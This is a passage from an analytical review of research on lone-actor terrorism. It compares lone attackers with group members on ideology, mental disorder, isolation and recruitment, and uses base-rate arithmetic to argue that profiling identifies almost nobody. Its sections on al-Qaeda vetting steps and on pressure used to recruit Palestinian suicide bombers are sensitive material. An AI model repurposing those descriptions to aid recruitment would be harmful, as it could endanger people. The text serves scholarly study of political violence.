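The attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026 was very different. According to ICCT's *San Diego as a Warning* (2026), Cain Clark, 17, and Caleb Vazquez, 18, killed a security guard and two other members of the community. They called themselves the "Sons of Tarrant" in the title of the manifesto they left, and their equipment carried neo-Nazi and accelerationist symbols. (Accelerationists want to hasten the collapse of society, in this case through a race war.) More than a year earlier, someone had warned the police about Vazquez, and a protective order had described a child "idolizing Nazis and mass shooters".

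Clark and Vazquez took their ideology from a recognisable movement and named the man they were imitating, though they may also have had other motives. ICCT mentions no organisation that directed the pair, so on present evidence they count as a lone dyad.

Their case also shows how much a classification can depend on the coder. A coder who sees an interest in mass shooters as separate from neo-Nazism could classify Vazquez as "fused", while one who thinks that neo-Nazis of this kind now routinely admire mass shooters would call him an ordinary accelerationist.

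### Are people in online communities alone?

Tibby found that the only thing everyone in the category shared was online engagement with extremist communities that cross national borders. The young people Yeo studied were also immersed in online networks. If lone attackers get their ideas, heroes and encouragement from other people, it is unclear in what sense they are alone.

Neumann argues that terrorists can now find online everything they once needed a group for, from indoctrination to practical guidance. Some movements provide online mentors and have changed their doctrines so that followers no longer need anyone's permission to attack.

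Lone attackers felt part of something larger before social media existed. Amir admitted that he might have physically acted alone, but said that "the finger of this whole nation" had helped to pull the trigger. *Scattered Attacks* describes lone attackers' ties to militant groups as more diffuse and contradictory than those of members, and leaves open how far a lone attacker "speaks for" a movement.

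An online community can give an attacker beliefs, admiration and sometimes advice, but it usually can't stop him. Its members may not know his name, he can ignore those who disagree, and if they throw him out he can join another forum the same day. If the question is who acts when nobody else can say no, he is alone, even if he spends all day talking to people who share his views. An attacker whose mentor directs the attack is a solo actor instead.

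Weak control of this kind also helps explain mixed beliefs. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues cite research by Jigsaw, a Google unit, based on interviews with former extremists. It suggests that white supremacists no longer have to find a group they fit into and can join the wider movement while keeping whatever peculiar ideas they already have. Brace, Baele and Ging, in *Where do ‘mixed, unclear, and unstable’ ideologies come from?*, report that people with such ideologies make up a growing share of those arrested for terrorism offences or referred to deradicalisation programmes in Europe and North America.

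The internet could have made both lone attacks and mixed ideologies more common, without either causing the other. Someone who spent years on the same forums as a lone attacker and then joined a cell might have equally mixed beliefs. Atomwaffen, a group that developed partly online, combined Nazism with occultism, Hindu imagery and near-worship of Charles Manson.

### Has anyone compared lone and group attackers?

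No study seems to have used the same measure of ideological coherence for lone attackers and group members. Spaaij had no group members to compare with his 74 cases. PERIL's published figures don't separate people who acted alone from those who acted with others.

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues come closest to testing this claim. Almost all of the 28 people with composite beliefs in their study acted alone, but this doesn't show that such beliefs are more common among lone actors than among group members. If 90% of all attackers in a period acted alone, about 90% of those with composite beliefs would be lone actors even if both kinds of attacker were equally likely to hold them. Neumann reports that lone actors carried out practically all major completed attacks in the European Union for several years in the 2020s.

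Their coding rules may also have biased the result. The researchers judged how central a belief was to someone's outlook partly by whether the person had ties to a group or movement that shared it. A group member was therefore more likely to be credited with a clear ideology than a lone actor who wrote the same things.

The sources similarly make group members' beliefs look more conventional. Neumann observes that analysts could usually deduce the ideology behind an attack from the doctrine of the organisation responsible. For a lone attacker, they read his manifesto and social media posts. Comparing group members with lone attackers on this evidence means comparing an organisation's official position with one person's private thoughts. Many members of the IRA or al-Qaeda may have held odd personal beliefs that nobody wrote down.

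Researchers can disagree about whether the same manifesto mixes ideologies. Patrick Crusius killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. Norris cites his manifesto as a mixture of left-wing and right-wing themes, but Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues think his concern for the environment belongs to an old tradition within white nationalism, so they don't count him as a composite case. They suspect some attackers seem incoherent only because the observer doesn't know the ideology well enough.

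There is also plenty of evidence that many lone attackers follow a movement closely. Spaaij's American cases included nine white supremacists, five Islamists and four opponents of abortion, though he warns that such labels can hide a mix of ideologies. Neumann describes a series of right-wing attacks in the late 2010s by people who shared Breivik's fear that Muslim immigrants were replacing Europeans. The 28 composite cases came from a search through hundreds of cases, although the true number is certainly higher.

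A fair comparison would use lone attackers and group members from the same movement and the same years. Researchers would need the same material on both, such as interviews and the contents of seized phones. Coders who didn't know which people had acted alone would then rate how far each person's beliefs departed from the movement's doctrine. The police and prison files that researchers have already used to compare mental disorder in the two groups may contain much of what the study would need.

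## Is there a single lone-attacker profile, and could it identify anyone?

Gill, Horgan and Deckert's *Bombing Alone* (2014) found no common profile among 119 lone attackers in the United States and Europe. Most were men, but only about half were single, about half were socially isolated and 40% were unemployed. Backgrounds also varied with the cause. Attackers inspired by al-Qaeda were younger than the rest, right-wing attackers were more often unemployed, and single-issue attackers more often had a criminal conviction.

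Excluding the lone dyads and solo actors leaves 87 of the 119, who were more likely than the other 32 to be isolated and to have military experience. Age doesn't help identify lone attackers, since the roughly 190 American cases in *Behavior Associations in Lone Actor Terrorists* (Altay, Baykal-Gürsoy and Hemmer, 2020) ranged from 15 to 88 years old.

Most of the 119 had in common that other people knew about their beliefs or plans. Others knew of their extremist beliefs in 79% of cases, family or friends knew of their intentions in 64%, and someone knew specific details of their preparations in 58%. These figures suggest that relatives and friends are often better placed than the police to notice a plot. But the figures cover only people who had attacked or planned to, so they don't show how often people hear similar talk that leads to nothing.

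### The disordered and the caring

McCauley and Moskalenko (2013), in *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists*, suggested that there might be two profiles. They started by asking why lone attackers would sacrifice themselves. Soldiers risk their lives largely for their comrades, and organisations can reward those who serve and punish those who don't. Lone attackers have no comrades or organisation, so something else must motivate them.

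"Disconnected-disordered" attackers have a grievance, experience with weapons and few social ties, and they often show signs of a psychological disorder. McCauley and Moskalenko drew this profile mainly from their earlier comparison, with Van Son, of assassins and school attackers. They use Nidal Hasan, the Fort Hood gunman, as an example. His parents had died, he seems to have had no close relationships after the army transferred him to Fort Hood, and he had bought a laser sight for his pistol. But he showed no sign of depression, so he was disconnected but not clearly disordered.

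"Caring-compelled" attackers feel other people's suffering unusually strongly and believe they have a personal duty to end or avenge it. The main example is Vera Zasulich, a Russian radical. In 1877 a governor named Trepov had a student prisoner flogged for failing to take off his hat. Zasulich had never met the student. She asked whether any revolutionary group planned to respond, and when she heard of no plans, she went to Trepov's public audience, shot him in the stomach and did not try to escape. A jury acquitted her. McCauley and Moskalenko found nothing in her life before or afterwards to suggest a mental disorder.

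They give two more examples of the caring profile. Clayton Waagner, an American thief, decided to fight abortion after holding his stillborn granddaughter. Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor distressed by the deaths of Muslim children, killed eight intelligence agents with a suicide bomb in Afghanistan in 2009.

None of the three is a clear example of a lone attacker. Zasulich planned two assassinations with a friend, and they drew lots to decide who would kill whom, so they look like a lone dyad. Al-Balawi got his bomb from militants he had met in Pakistan, so he was closer to a solo actor. Waagner did work alone, but he could not bring himself to shoot the doctors he had stalked. Instead, he sent abortion clinics more than 500 letters containing powder that he falsely claimed was anthrax. He also said he had heard the voice of God, which some coders would record as a suspected disorder.

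McCauley and Moskalenko hypothesize that caring-compelled attackers are the less common kind. They put more weight on means and opportunity. Al-Balawi had praised jihad online for years without acting, and his father thought he would have stayed behind his computer forever if Jordanian intelligence had not recruited him and sent him to Pakistan. On this view, the most dangerous sign is a radical opinion combined with the practical ability to act on it, rather than a personality type. Investigators might have learned more from Hasan's purchase of a gun he had no professional need for than from his grievances.

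### Do the data sort themselves into these types?

One way to test a typology is to give a computer the attackers' traits, without any labels, and see which people it puts together. Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, did this with 68 American lone-actor terrorists and 115 mass murderers, people who had killed at least four victims on their own in attacks that were not domestic or gang-related. Sorting all 183 by background produced three clusters:

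| | Stable | Criminal | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | 33% | 41% | 67% |
| Socially isolated | 32% | 22% | 52% |
| Chronic stress | 0% | 53% | 92% |
| Criminal conviction | 26% | 100% | 9% |
| **Share of the terrorists** | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| **Share of the mass murderers** | 19% | 37% | 44% |

(The paper prints 47.3% for the share of terrorists in the stable cluster, but its other figures imply 33 of 68, or 48.5%.)

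The unstable cluster looks a lot like the disconnected-disordered profile, but only about one lone terrorist in five belongs to it, so it can't be the usual kind. The stable cluster could include people like Zasulich, but it doesn't show that there are many of them, because none of the measured traits captured how much someone cared about others. People were placed in it mostly because they lacked other troubles, though a third of them had a mental illness. The criminal cluster matches neither profile. Waagner, who had convictions for theft and burglary, would presumably fall into it even though he is one of the three caring cases.

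The clusters also overlap. They scored 0.2, which counts as fair, on a standard measure of cluster separation that runs from −1 to 1. Clemmow and colleagues therefore describe them as patterns of traits rather than types of people.

Altay and colleagues grouped their American attackers in several ways, including by ideology and behaviour, and found that different kinds of attacker tended to follow different sequences on the way to violence. Their 25 yes-or-no characteristics include criminal record, weapons training and choice of target, but not mental disorder or concern for others, so the groupings can't show whether McCauley and Moskalenko were right.

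### People who kill alone for other reasons

Lone attackers and group members share a political motive but differ in whether they act alone. Comparing lone attackers with people who kill alone for non-political reasons can help show whether the attackers' traits are linked to politics or to acting alone. If lone attackers had far more mental disorder than these other killers, extreme politics might attract troubled people. If the two are much alike, the traits probably go with acting alone, whatever the motive.

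*European Lone Actor Terrorists Versus "Common" Homicide Offenders* (Liem, van Buuren and colleagues, 2018) compared 98 lone attackers with 300 ordinary killers from Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden. It found the two groups broadly similar except in substance use, weapons and targets, though the result for mental illness depends heavily on how one treats missing information.

A follow-up, *Cut from the same cloth?* (Liem, van Buuren and Schönberger, 2018), excluded the sample's pairs and trios, and any killers with accomplices, which left 66 lone attackers and 249 other killers. There was some indication of mental illness in 48.5% of the attackers and 49.4% of the killers. The match is less meaningful than it looks, because information was again missing for 160 of the 249 killers.

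The lone attackers' own rate had been 37% in the larger sample. It may have risen to 48.5% because the follow-up left out pairs and trios, although it also added attacks from 2015 and 2016. The rate again varied by cause, with signs of mental illness in 28% of the religiously inspired attackers, 50% of the right-wing ones and 72% of those with miscellaneous motives, a category that included six school shooters.

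The two samples were quite different in other ways. The lone attackers were younger, better educated, and far less likely to have a history of substance use (21% against 81%) or violence (30% against 59%). More than three-quarters of them attacked strangers, while about 90% of the other killers knew their victims and about two in five had murdered a partner or another relative. People who kill in a family quarrel rarely consider whether to recruit anyone, so ordinary homicide is a poor comparison for planned public violence.

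Mass murderers are a better comparison because they also plan public attacks. In a study summarised by Liem and colleagues, Horgan and colleagues found no significant differences in social background between American lone actors and solo mass murderers. The lone actors were more isolated and had more military experience, while the mass murderers had more long-term stress and substance abuse.

The cluster analysis by Clemmow and colleagues, which seems to draw on much of the same data, found differences between mass murderers and terrorists. Mass murderers were more than twice as likely to be in the unstable cluster. A quarter of them had been under severe stress from personal relationships before the attack, compared with 6% of the terrorists. Sixty percent of the mass murderers had no recorded connections to accomplices or like-minded people, compared with 16% of the terrorists. Still, no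 cluster contained only one kind of offender.

The killers without a political cause were, if anything, more troubled than those with one. This fits the idea that disorder is more common among attackers with fewer ties to other people, which is also the pattern among political attackers. It is hard to explain if extreme politics accounts for the disorder among lone attackers.

There are two reasons for caution. A full test would need to include people who kill in groups for non-political reasons, such as gang members, and these studies don't. The line between political and personal violence is also blurred. As Liem and colleagues note, Fein and Vossekuil found that some assassins had presented private motives as political ones. If researchers count such people as terrorists, that classification produces some of the resemblance to other killers.

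### Asking the public the same questions

A trait can be common among attackers and just as common among everyone else. In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) checked for this by turning a list of lone-attacker traits into a questionnaire. They gave it to 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe, and compared the answers with records of 125 lone-actor terrorists.

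The researchers worried that people would lie about sensitive matters, so they tried an indirect method on some of the sample. One group saw five harmless statements and another saw the same five plus a sensitive one. Each person reported only how many were true, which kept individual answers secret. The difference between the two groups' averages should equal the share of people for whom the sensitive statement was true. The method failed, giving estimates below zero for 17 of 25 statements, including −40% for contact with extremists online. For the sensitive items, the researchers therefore relied on 706 people who had answered directly.

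The lone attackers were more likely than the public to have a criminal conviction, a history of substance abuse, military experience, low self-control or a diagnosed mental disorder. But 26.2% of the public reported a disorder, and many other supposed warning signs were more common among the public, including being bullied, money troubles and relationship problems. Members of the public reported an average of 5.3 recent stresses and setbacks, compared with 3.2 for the attackers.

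Part of that last difference is surely an artefact, because people remember when someone broke a promise to them, but reporters seldom mention broken promises in a story about a terrorist. The gap in convictions may also partly reflect sex, since men are convicted of crimes far more often than women. Of the attackers, 98% were men, while 55% of the public sample were women.

Contact with extremism was common too. About a fifth of those asked had looked at an extremist group's propaganda, and 22.6% of the full sample knew of someone with an extremist ideology. Some 7.8% said they had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. The sample wasn't representative, but the same rate in a country with 50 million adults would mean about four million had witnessed such a threat. This limits how much the finding that somebody usually knew could help identify an attacker.

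### What happens when attackers are one in a million

Even a trait that really is much more common among attackers identifies almost nobody, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that one person in a million attacks in a given year. Suppose also that 8% of attackers have schizophrenia, compared with 1% of the public, which is close to what Corner, Gill and Mason found. The yearly risk for a person with schizophrenia is then:

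(8% ÷ 1%) × 1 in 1,000,000 = 8 in 1,000,000

In a country of 50 million people, the numbers would look like this:

| | Attack this year | Don't attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 4 | 499,996 | 500,000 |
| No schizophrenia | 46 | 49,499,954 | 49,500,000 |

If police watched everyone with schizophrenia, they would be watching 125,000 people for each attacker among them, and they would still miss 46 of the 50 attackers.

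One in a million is also far too high for most places. Liem and colleagues counted 66 people who carried out attacks strictly alone over 17 years in 30 European countries with a combined population of more than 500 million. That is roughly one person in 130 million each year. An eightfold increase would bring that to about one in 16 million.

The overall rate of mental disorder among the lone attackers Corner and Gill studied was close to the public's. On their figures, someone with a history of disorder is only about 1.1 times as likely as the average person to become a lone attacker. Their odds ratio of 13.49 compares lone attackers with group members, so it does not measure risk relative to the general public.

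Even a much better test would have the same problem. A questionnaire that correctly flagged 99% of future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 50 attackers and 500,000 harmless people in the country of 50 million. Threat assessors partly avoid this problem because they start with people who have already alarmed someone, and attackers are less rare in that group. Clemmow and colleagues also point out that an assessor needs to know whether a trait matters in a particular case, not just whether the person has it. For example, a broken relationship may be central to one man's plans even though millions of people have had one.

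The difference between lone attackers and group members still matters. If lone actors went from 10% to 90% of all attackers, the share of attackers with a mental health difficulty would rise from about 22% to 35%, using the pooled rates from Sarma and colleagues (36.1% for lone actors and 20.5% for other terrorists). That would be a substantial change in who commits political violence, but it would still give a doctor no reason to suspect a patient with a mental health difficulty.

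### Stigma

People often confuse the share of attackers who are mentally ill with the share of mentally ill people who attack. R Street Institute's *Unpacking the Relationship Between Mental Illness and Violence* (2026) observes that people often speculate about the perpetrator's mental health after a highly publicised act of violence, and that misconceptions and stereotypes influence how the public sees the link between mental illness and violence.

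Serious mental illness is modestly linked to violence in general. In one study the institute describes, 7% of people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression committed a minor or serious act of violence within a year, compared with 2% of people without these illnesses. Both figures exclude people with a substance use disorder. The three illnesses alone accounted for only about 4% of all violence.

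Nobody seems to have directly measured how much research on lone attackers has added to the stigma of mental illness. But a man who expects a diagnosis to put him on a watch list has a good reason to avoid a psychiatrist. If James and colleagues are right that treatment could have stopped some of the attacks on European politicians, frightening people away from care could make attacks slightly more likely. It could also leave a great many harmless people untreated.

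## Why would groups contain fewer people with these traits?

A man who wants to commit political violence with other people has to find them, persuade them to trust him and keep their trust until the attack. A mental disorder, an isolated life or a strange ideology could get in his way at any of these points. Belonging to a group might also change how much personal motivation someone needs before using violence. There are four main explanations of this kind, and they predict different things:

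| Explanation | Expected rate of disorder in groups | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters turn away people who seem unreliable | Below the public's | Some lone attackers tried to join a group and failed |
| Isolated people never find a group, or don't last in one | Below the public's, if disorder isolates people | Lone attackers have poor social skills, and ordinary crime shows the same pattern |
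| Members restrain one another | Ordinary among members, lower among those who attack | Comrades stop or expel troubled members |
| Group pressure moves ordinary people to violence | About the same as the public's | Some members would never have acted alone |

All four explanations could be true at once, and there are other possibilities. *Empirical Exploration into the Discrepancy of Mental Disorder across Group-Actor Terrorists*, a 2016 conference paper, also considers early life experiences, stress and the role a person plays in the group.

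Group pressure can explain why lone attackers, who act without it, have unusual traits more often than group members do, but it can't explain a rate of mental disorder among members below the public's. If members do have a lower rate, as the pooled data weakly suggest, something must also be keeping people with disorders out of groups or holding them back from joining.

### What recruiters look for

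*The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) presents a mathematical model of a government, a terrorist organisation and its potential volunteers. In the model, people with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer because they give up less by leaving ordinary work. But the organisation screens volunteers for quality, so the people it uses are neither poor nor uneducated. The model can therefore explain why terrorists are not especially poor even though terrorism is more common when the economy is weak.

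The model is about ability and education, but the same reasoning could apply to mental health. If a group has more volunteers than it needs and rejects anyone who seems unstable, few of its members might have a mental disorder even if many of its volunteers did. IRA members might have seemed normal because the IRA turned away volunteers who seemed unstable.

Recruiters also worry about spies. Hegghammer (2013), in *The recruiter’s dilemma*, studied how al-Qaeda's Saudi branch chose its members between 2002 and 2006, using its magazines, films and biographies of dead fighters. He treats recruitment as a game of trust. The recruiter can't observe loyalty directly, so he looks for signs that a genuine recruit can easily show but an informer would find costly to fake. In Saudi Arabia this took three steps:

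1. Recruiters met candidates at private gatherings of war veterans or at radical preachers' lectures, and watched how they behaved.
2. They steered the conversation towards foreign battlefields, weapons, and the songs and poems of the training camps, which an impostor would struggle to discuss convincingly.
3. They asked the candidate to do something risky, such as hosting a wanted man, or to live full-time in a training camp.

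Praising Osama bin Laden did little to help a man join, because anyone could do it. Having fought abroad helped a great deal, and at least 38 of the 69 most prominent members had done so. A man who had not could still join if a veteran vouched for him.

Hegghammer didn't measure mental disorder, and these recruiters were trying to exclude informers rather than people who were ill. Still, an isolated man would have done badly, because nobody would have invited him to the gatherings or vouched for him, and he would have had to share a house with strangers for weeks. One jihadist manual lists fourteen qualities of a good member, including maturity, patience, tranquillity and the ability to keep secrets. Someone having a psychotic episode would find it hard to show several of these.

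Strict recruitment can also turn people into lone attackers. When would-be members wrote to email addresses the Saudi group had published, its leaders apologised that they could not accept recruits over the internet and told them to form their own cells. One man lacked the right connections and had so much trouble finding collaborators that he carried out his attack alone. Nothing in the account suggests that he was ill.

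Not every group can be so selective. Hegghammer cites the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein's argument that rebel groups with plenty of money attract larger numbers of less committed people. If screening keeps disorder rare, disorder should be more common in organisations that recruit many people quickly. CREST reports above-average rates of severe disorder among foreign fighters, which would fit this, because the Islamic State recruited thousands of foreigners in a few years. But the war may have caused some of that disorder.

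### Wanting to join and failing

Schuurman and Carthy provide some of the best evidence that lone attackers lack the social means to join a group. They compared 45 lone actors with 58 group actors, all right-wing extremists or jihadists who had planned, prepared or carried out an attack in a Western country where they had strong ties.

| | Lone actors | Group actors |
|---|---|---|
| Poor social skills, in other people's view | 61.9% (26 of 42) | 23.1% (12 of 52) |
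| Mental disorder before radicalisation | 23.7% (9 of 38) | 9.4% (5 of 53) |
| Mental disorder during radicalisation | 23.8% (10 of 42) | 9.4% (5 of 53) |
| Non-violent activism during radicalisation | 15.6% (7 of 45) | 32.8% (19 of 58) |
| Raising children during radicalisation | 6.7% (3 of 45) | 20.7% (12 of 58) |
| Movement active in prisons | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 90.6% (48 of 53) |
| Average age when radicalisation began | 23.8 | 20.8 |

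The lone actors were also much more isolated than the group actors, with average scores 0.95 standard deviations apart on a five-point scale. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average lone actor would be more isolated than about 83% of the group actors.

The gap in mental disorder narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). The odds ratio during radicalisation is 3.0, close to Hewitt's 3.2. But only 15 people in the comparison had a disorder, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.9 to 9.6. The result is compatible with almost any of the earlier estimates, including no gap.

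Schuurman and Carthy suggest that isolation may be more typical of lone actors than mental disorder is. They think cells and extremist groups may be less likely to accept people with poor social skills, and that at least some lone actors attacked alone as a last resort rather than to avoid detection. They interpret other differences as also reflecting how easily people could join a group. Group actors had more extensive criminal histories, and people meet extremists in criminal circles and prisons. A movement that is active in prisons probably recruits energetically elsewhere too, so its sympathisers have more chances to join.

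This is plausible, but the study doesn't record how many of the 45 had tried to join a group. Some of the lone offenders the FBI studied had been rejected by a group, though not necessarily an extremist one. Some lone attackers may also not have wanted company.

Hindsight may have inflated the figures for social skills as well. Schuurman and Carthy coded how other people perceived the attacker, and for about four in five cases they had only secondary sources, such as press reports and court verdicts. They compared about 35 traits, so chance could produce one or two significant differences, but the differences in social skills and isolation are far too large to be explained that way.

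In a further analysis, the combination of traits that best separated the two types was a shorter criminal history, a later start to radicalisation and being single. Social skills were not part of that combination, perhaps because they overlap with being single, but the paper's counts for relationships don't add up, so that part of the result is hard to rely on. Lone actors were not cut off from everyone, and the two types did not differ in whether they had "pro-social" ties while they were radicalising.

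### How the need for accomplices could filter people out

A simple calculation can show how large a gap other people's reluctance might produce. Call the person who first wants to attack the initiator, and suppose that 30% of initiators have some trait that puts others off. Suppose also that each person whose help they need is half as likely to join them as to join anyone else. This is filtering by collaborators in its simplest form, and the share of successful team-builders who have the trait is:

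share = (0.30 × 0.5ⁿ) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.70)

where n is the number of recruits the attack requires. The last column of the table uses the same formula but assumes that recruits prefer initiators with the trait by 1.5 to 1.

| Recruits needed | Recruits are half as likely to join | Recruits are 1.5 times as likely to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 49.1% |
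| 3 | 5.1% | 59.1% |

Each extra recruit halves the odds that a team's leader has these traits. Moderate reluctance to join such a leader therefore has a large combined effect, even if no single recruit is very good at recognizing the traits. With three recruits, the odds ratio between people who act alone and people who lead a team is 8, about the same as in the far-right comparison by Gruenewald and colleagues.

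Some unusual traits attract followers, as in the last column. A person with grandiose confidence may seem like a born leader, and the Lord's Resistance Army formed around a man who claimed religious visions. If recruits even slightly favour leaders with a certain trait, that trait becomes more common among leaders as the number of recruits they need increases. Filtering therefore may not remove every dangerous trait.

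The 30% and the half are illustrative numbers, not estimates. The model also assumes that recruits decide independently and are equally reluctant, and that an initiator gets one attempt to fill each place. If he can keep asking, the filter weakens. Suppose each person he approaches has a 20% chance of agreeing, or 10% if the initiator has the trait. After up to ten attempts, 89% of initiators without the trait would have found a partner, compared with 65% of those with it. The share with the trait among initiators who found one partner would be 24%, not 17.6%. But few plotters could risk ten attempts, because everyone who refuses knows about the plan and could go to the police.

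Isolation can also keep people with these traits out of groups, even if nobody rejects them for the trait. Suppose each person asked has a one-in-five chance of agreeing to join, whoever asks. An initiator with ten people to ask has an 89% chance of finding a partner, while one with only three has a 49% chance. A low rate of disorder in groups therefore can't by itself show whether recruiters rejected people with disorders or whether those people had few others to ask.

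The lone dyads in England and Wales offer a rough test of the model. There, 57% of lone actors had mental health conditions. Halving the odds once gives a predicted rate of 40% for dyads, which is roughly consistent with the observed 45%. Three or four recruits would bring the predicted rate down to about 10%, the rate Kenyon and colleagues found in groups.

This agreement is only weak evidence for the model. With only 20 people in dyads, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%, so a single partner might not filter anyone out. The study's rate also covers both members of a pair, while the model describes only the initiator. The model doesn't fit the figures from Corner and colleagues either. Their rate of 40% for lone actors leads the model to predict 25% for pairs, but they found just over 5%.

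Pairs may also form differently from larger groups. A spouse (as in San Bernardino), brother or old friend already knows about someone's troubles and may join him anyway, whereas a stranger would refuse. If so, filtering would be strong only when the initiator has to recruit beyond the people closest to him.

### The bombers whom groups chose

Palestinian organisations in the early 2000s said they screened suicide bombers carefully. For *Making Palestinian “Martyrdom Operations”/“Suicide Attacks”* (2009), Merari, Fighel and colleagues interviewed 14 organisers from Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and Fatah who had prepared 52 attacks between them. Most said they would not take mentally unstable candidates, criminals or people who wanted to die for personal reasons.

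The tests that found so much depression among would-be suicide bombers suggest otherwise. Merari's team compared 15 of these bombers with 12 men in prison for other terrorist offences, matched by age, education, marital status, organisation and time in jail. The results below come from a review of Merari's book *Driven to Death* by McCauley and Moskalenko (2010), in *Do Suicide Terrorists Have Personality Problems?*

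| | Would-be bombers | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 53% | 8% |
| Suicidal tendencies | 40% | 0% |
| Impulsive or unstable tendencies | 27% | 67% |
| Psychopathic tendencies | 0% | 25% |

A bomber's job lasts a few days, so the qualities that make a good long-term member matter less. Nearly all the organisers saw previous membership as a disadvantage, because Israeli intelligence might recognise the bomber. Organisers who wanted an unknown and obedient young man could easily recruit one who was lonely or unhappy. The US National Institute of Justice reports Merari's view that suicide attackers are typically socially marginalised and have low self-esteem, traits that might have kept them out of other jobs in the same organisation.

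The organisers may have been sincere and failed to notice the depression, since they usually met a candidate only two or three times and spent those meetings on practical instructions. Their accounts of recruitment were also unreliable. Most insisted that every bomber had volunteered, but court records show that a recruiter had approached 46% of the candidates whose recruitment was clearly documented.

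The percentages come from very few people. The figures for depression represent eight of the 15 would-be bombers and one of the 12 other prisoners. A gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain it, but the sample may be unusual. Every would-be bomber had survived, and people who abandon an attack or get caught may be more depressed or hesitant than those who complete one. Failing at a suicide mission could also cause depression.

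Other researchers have challenged the results. McCauley and Moskalenko question Merari's diagnosis of avoidant-dependent personality disorder in most of the would-be bombers. They point out that about half of the bombers apparently volunteered for a suicide mission, which someone so passive would be unlikely to do. Araj (2012), in *Are Suicide Bombers Suicidal?*, doubts that the sample was representative, suspects that the interviewers and the setting influenced the answers, and cites interviews with bombers' relatives that contradict Merari's conclusions. Merari evidently replied, because Araj and Brym (2012) published a rejoinder to him, *Suicidality and Suicide Bombing Revisited*.

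Even if Merari overestimated depression among the bombers, the organisers don't seem to have kept depressed people out of this role. So a general refusal to use people who are struggling can't explain why disorder is rarer in groups. A group might reject a depressed man as a bomb-maker but accept him as a bomber.

### Pressure and restraint

The same interviews contain clear examples of group pressure. Majed, an 18-year-old from a well-to-do family, was preparing to study abroad when a Hamas commander asked him to carry out a suicide attack. He disliked the idea but "did not know how to say no", and he agreed, hoping to leave the country first. The commander moved faster than he expected. Majed had already recorded his farewell video when he was arrested, a day before he might have set out.

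Salah told a Fatah commander that he didn't want to die. His recruiter, who had been taking him for a walk every evening, then offered his family $25,000. After several more meetings he gave in. Neither young man seems likely to have attacked anyone on his own initiative.

Cases like these support the idea that a group can lead people to commit violence even if they have no strong disposition towards it. But the pressure works best on compliant people. Psychologists assessed Salah as having a dependent personality, and Merari and colleagues attribute his agreement to his difficulty refusing people he saw as authority figures. Group members may need less anger or desperation than lone actors to commit violence, but more compliance. Comparisons of mental disorder alone could miss this difference.

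Pressure also fails often. Of the 61 bombers these organisers prepared, 36% abandoned the mission. One Fatah organiser had an explosive belt ready, but his first candidate went home to say goodbye to his parents and never came back. The second backed out, agreed again and then asked to wait until his mother recovered from an illness, so the organiser dropped him as unreliable.

Some evidence also suggests that groups restrain their members. All five Hamas organisers said they would suspend suicide attacks if their political leaders told them to, and so did four of the five from Islamic Jihad. Three of the four from Fatah, which had little central control by then, said they would make their own decisions. In Saudi Arabia, a man who had chosen his own targets for an attack met an al-Qaeda leader, who told him to wait.

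These leaders controlled when and where violence happened. None of these accounts describes anyone calming a disturbed comrade or talking him out of killing, so there is little evidence for that kind of restraint. A better test would compare members who carried out attacks with members of the same group who did not. If comrades hold back troubled people, mental disorder should be more common among the members who never attacked.

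Families may restrain people more than comrades do. Eight of the ten organisers who answered a question about relatives said they would cancel an operation at once if the bomber's family found out, because the family would do anything to stop it. A man who lives alone and sees nobody has neither a commander to give him orders nor parents who would notice that something is wrong.

### Killings with no recruiter

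Ordinary homicide is a useful comparison because no political organisation screens the killers. If mental disorder is also rarer among people who kill together for non-political reasons than among those who kill alone, screening by terrorist recruiters can't be the whole explanation.

*Comparison of a national sample of homicides* (Roscoe, Rahman and colleagues, 2012) covers 5,806 homicides in England and Wales between 1997 and 2006. Two or more convicted offenders had committed 1,485 of them, about a quarter. These offenders were less likely than lone killers to be mentally ill at the time, and were younger and more often single.

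In Schuurman and Carthy's terrorism study, being single was more typical of *lone* attackers, so the two patterns are not identical. Because so many lone killings are domestic, some of the difference in mental illness could reflect the type of killing rather than difficulty finding accomplices.

Finnish data show that the type of disorder matters. Ahlgren‐Rimpilainen and Rautanen (2023), in *Partners in crime*, used forensic psychiatric reports from 2000 to 2020 to compare 165 people who had committed serious crimes together with 2,494 who had acted alone:

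| | Acted together | Acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 12% | 26% |
| Any personality disorder | 89% | 76% |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 49% | 32% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 79% | 69% |

Psychiatrists had examined everyone in both samples, so uneven press coverage can't explain the differences. The offenders who acted together belonged to 75 groups with an average of 2.2 members, or 1.2 partners each. Their odds of psychosis were 39% of those for people who acted alone, and halving the odds for each partner would give 44%. The match may be a coincidence, especially as the Finnish figures include every offender, not just the initiators, but it suggests that a factor of one half is not absurd.

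*Guilty or not guilty by reason of insanity?*, a study of murderers whom courts had sent for psychiatric examination, found an even larger difference. Eleven of the murderers found guilty (19.6%) had an accomplice, compared with one of those found not guilty by reason of insanity (1.4%). Nearly 89% of the insanity group had schizophrenia. Part of the difference may be because judges are less willing to accept an insanity plea from someone who planned a murder with a partner.

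Psychosis can make it hard to plan with other people, and it can scare off potential accomplices. This is probably true for both political and ordinary violence, and it fits the finding that schizophrenia is the disorder most clearly overrepresented among lone political attackers. Antisocial personality disorder doesn't seem to have the same effect. In Finland it was more common among people who had accomplices, so someone who is callous and impulsive but not psychotic may have little trouble finding others to help.

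## Who acted, and with what effect, once an attack no longer needed an organisation?

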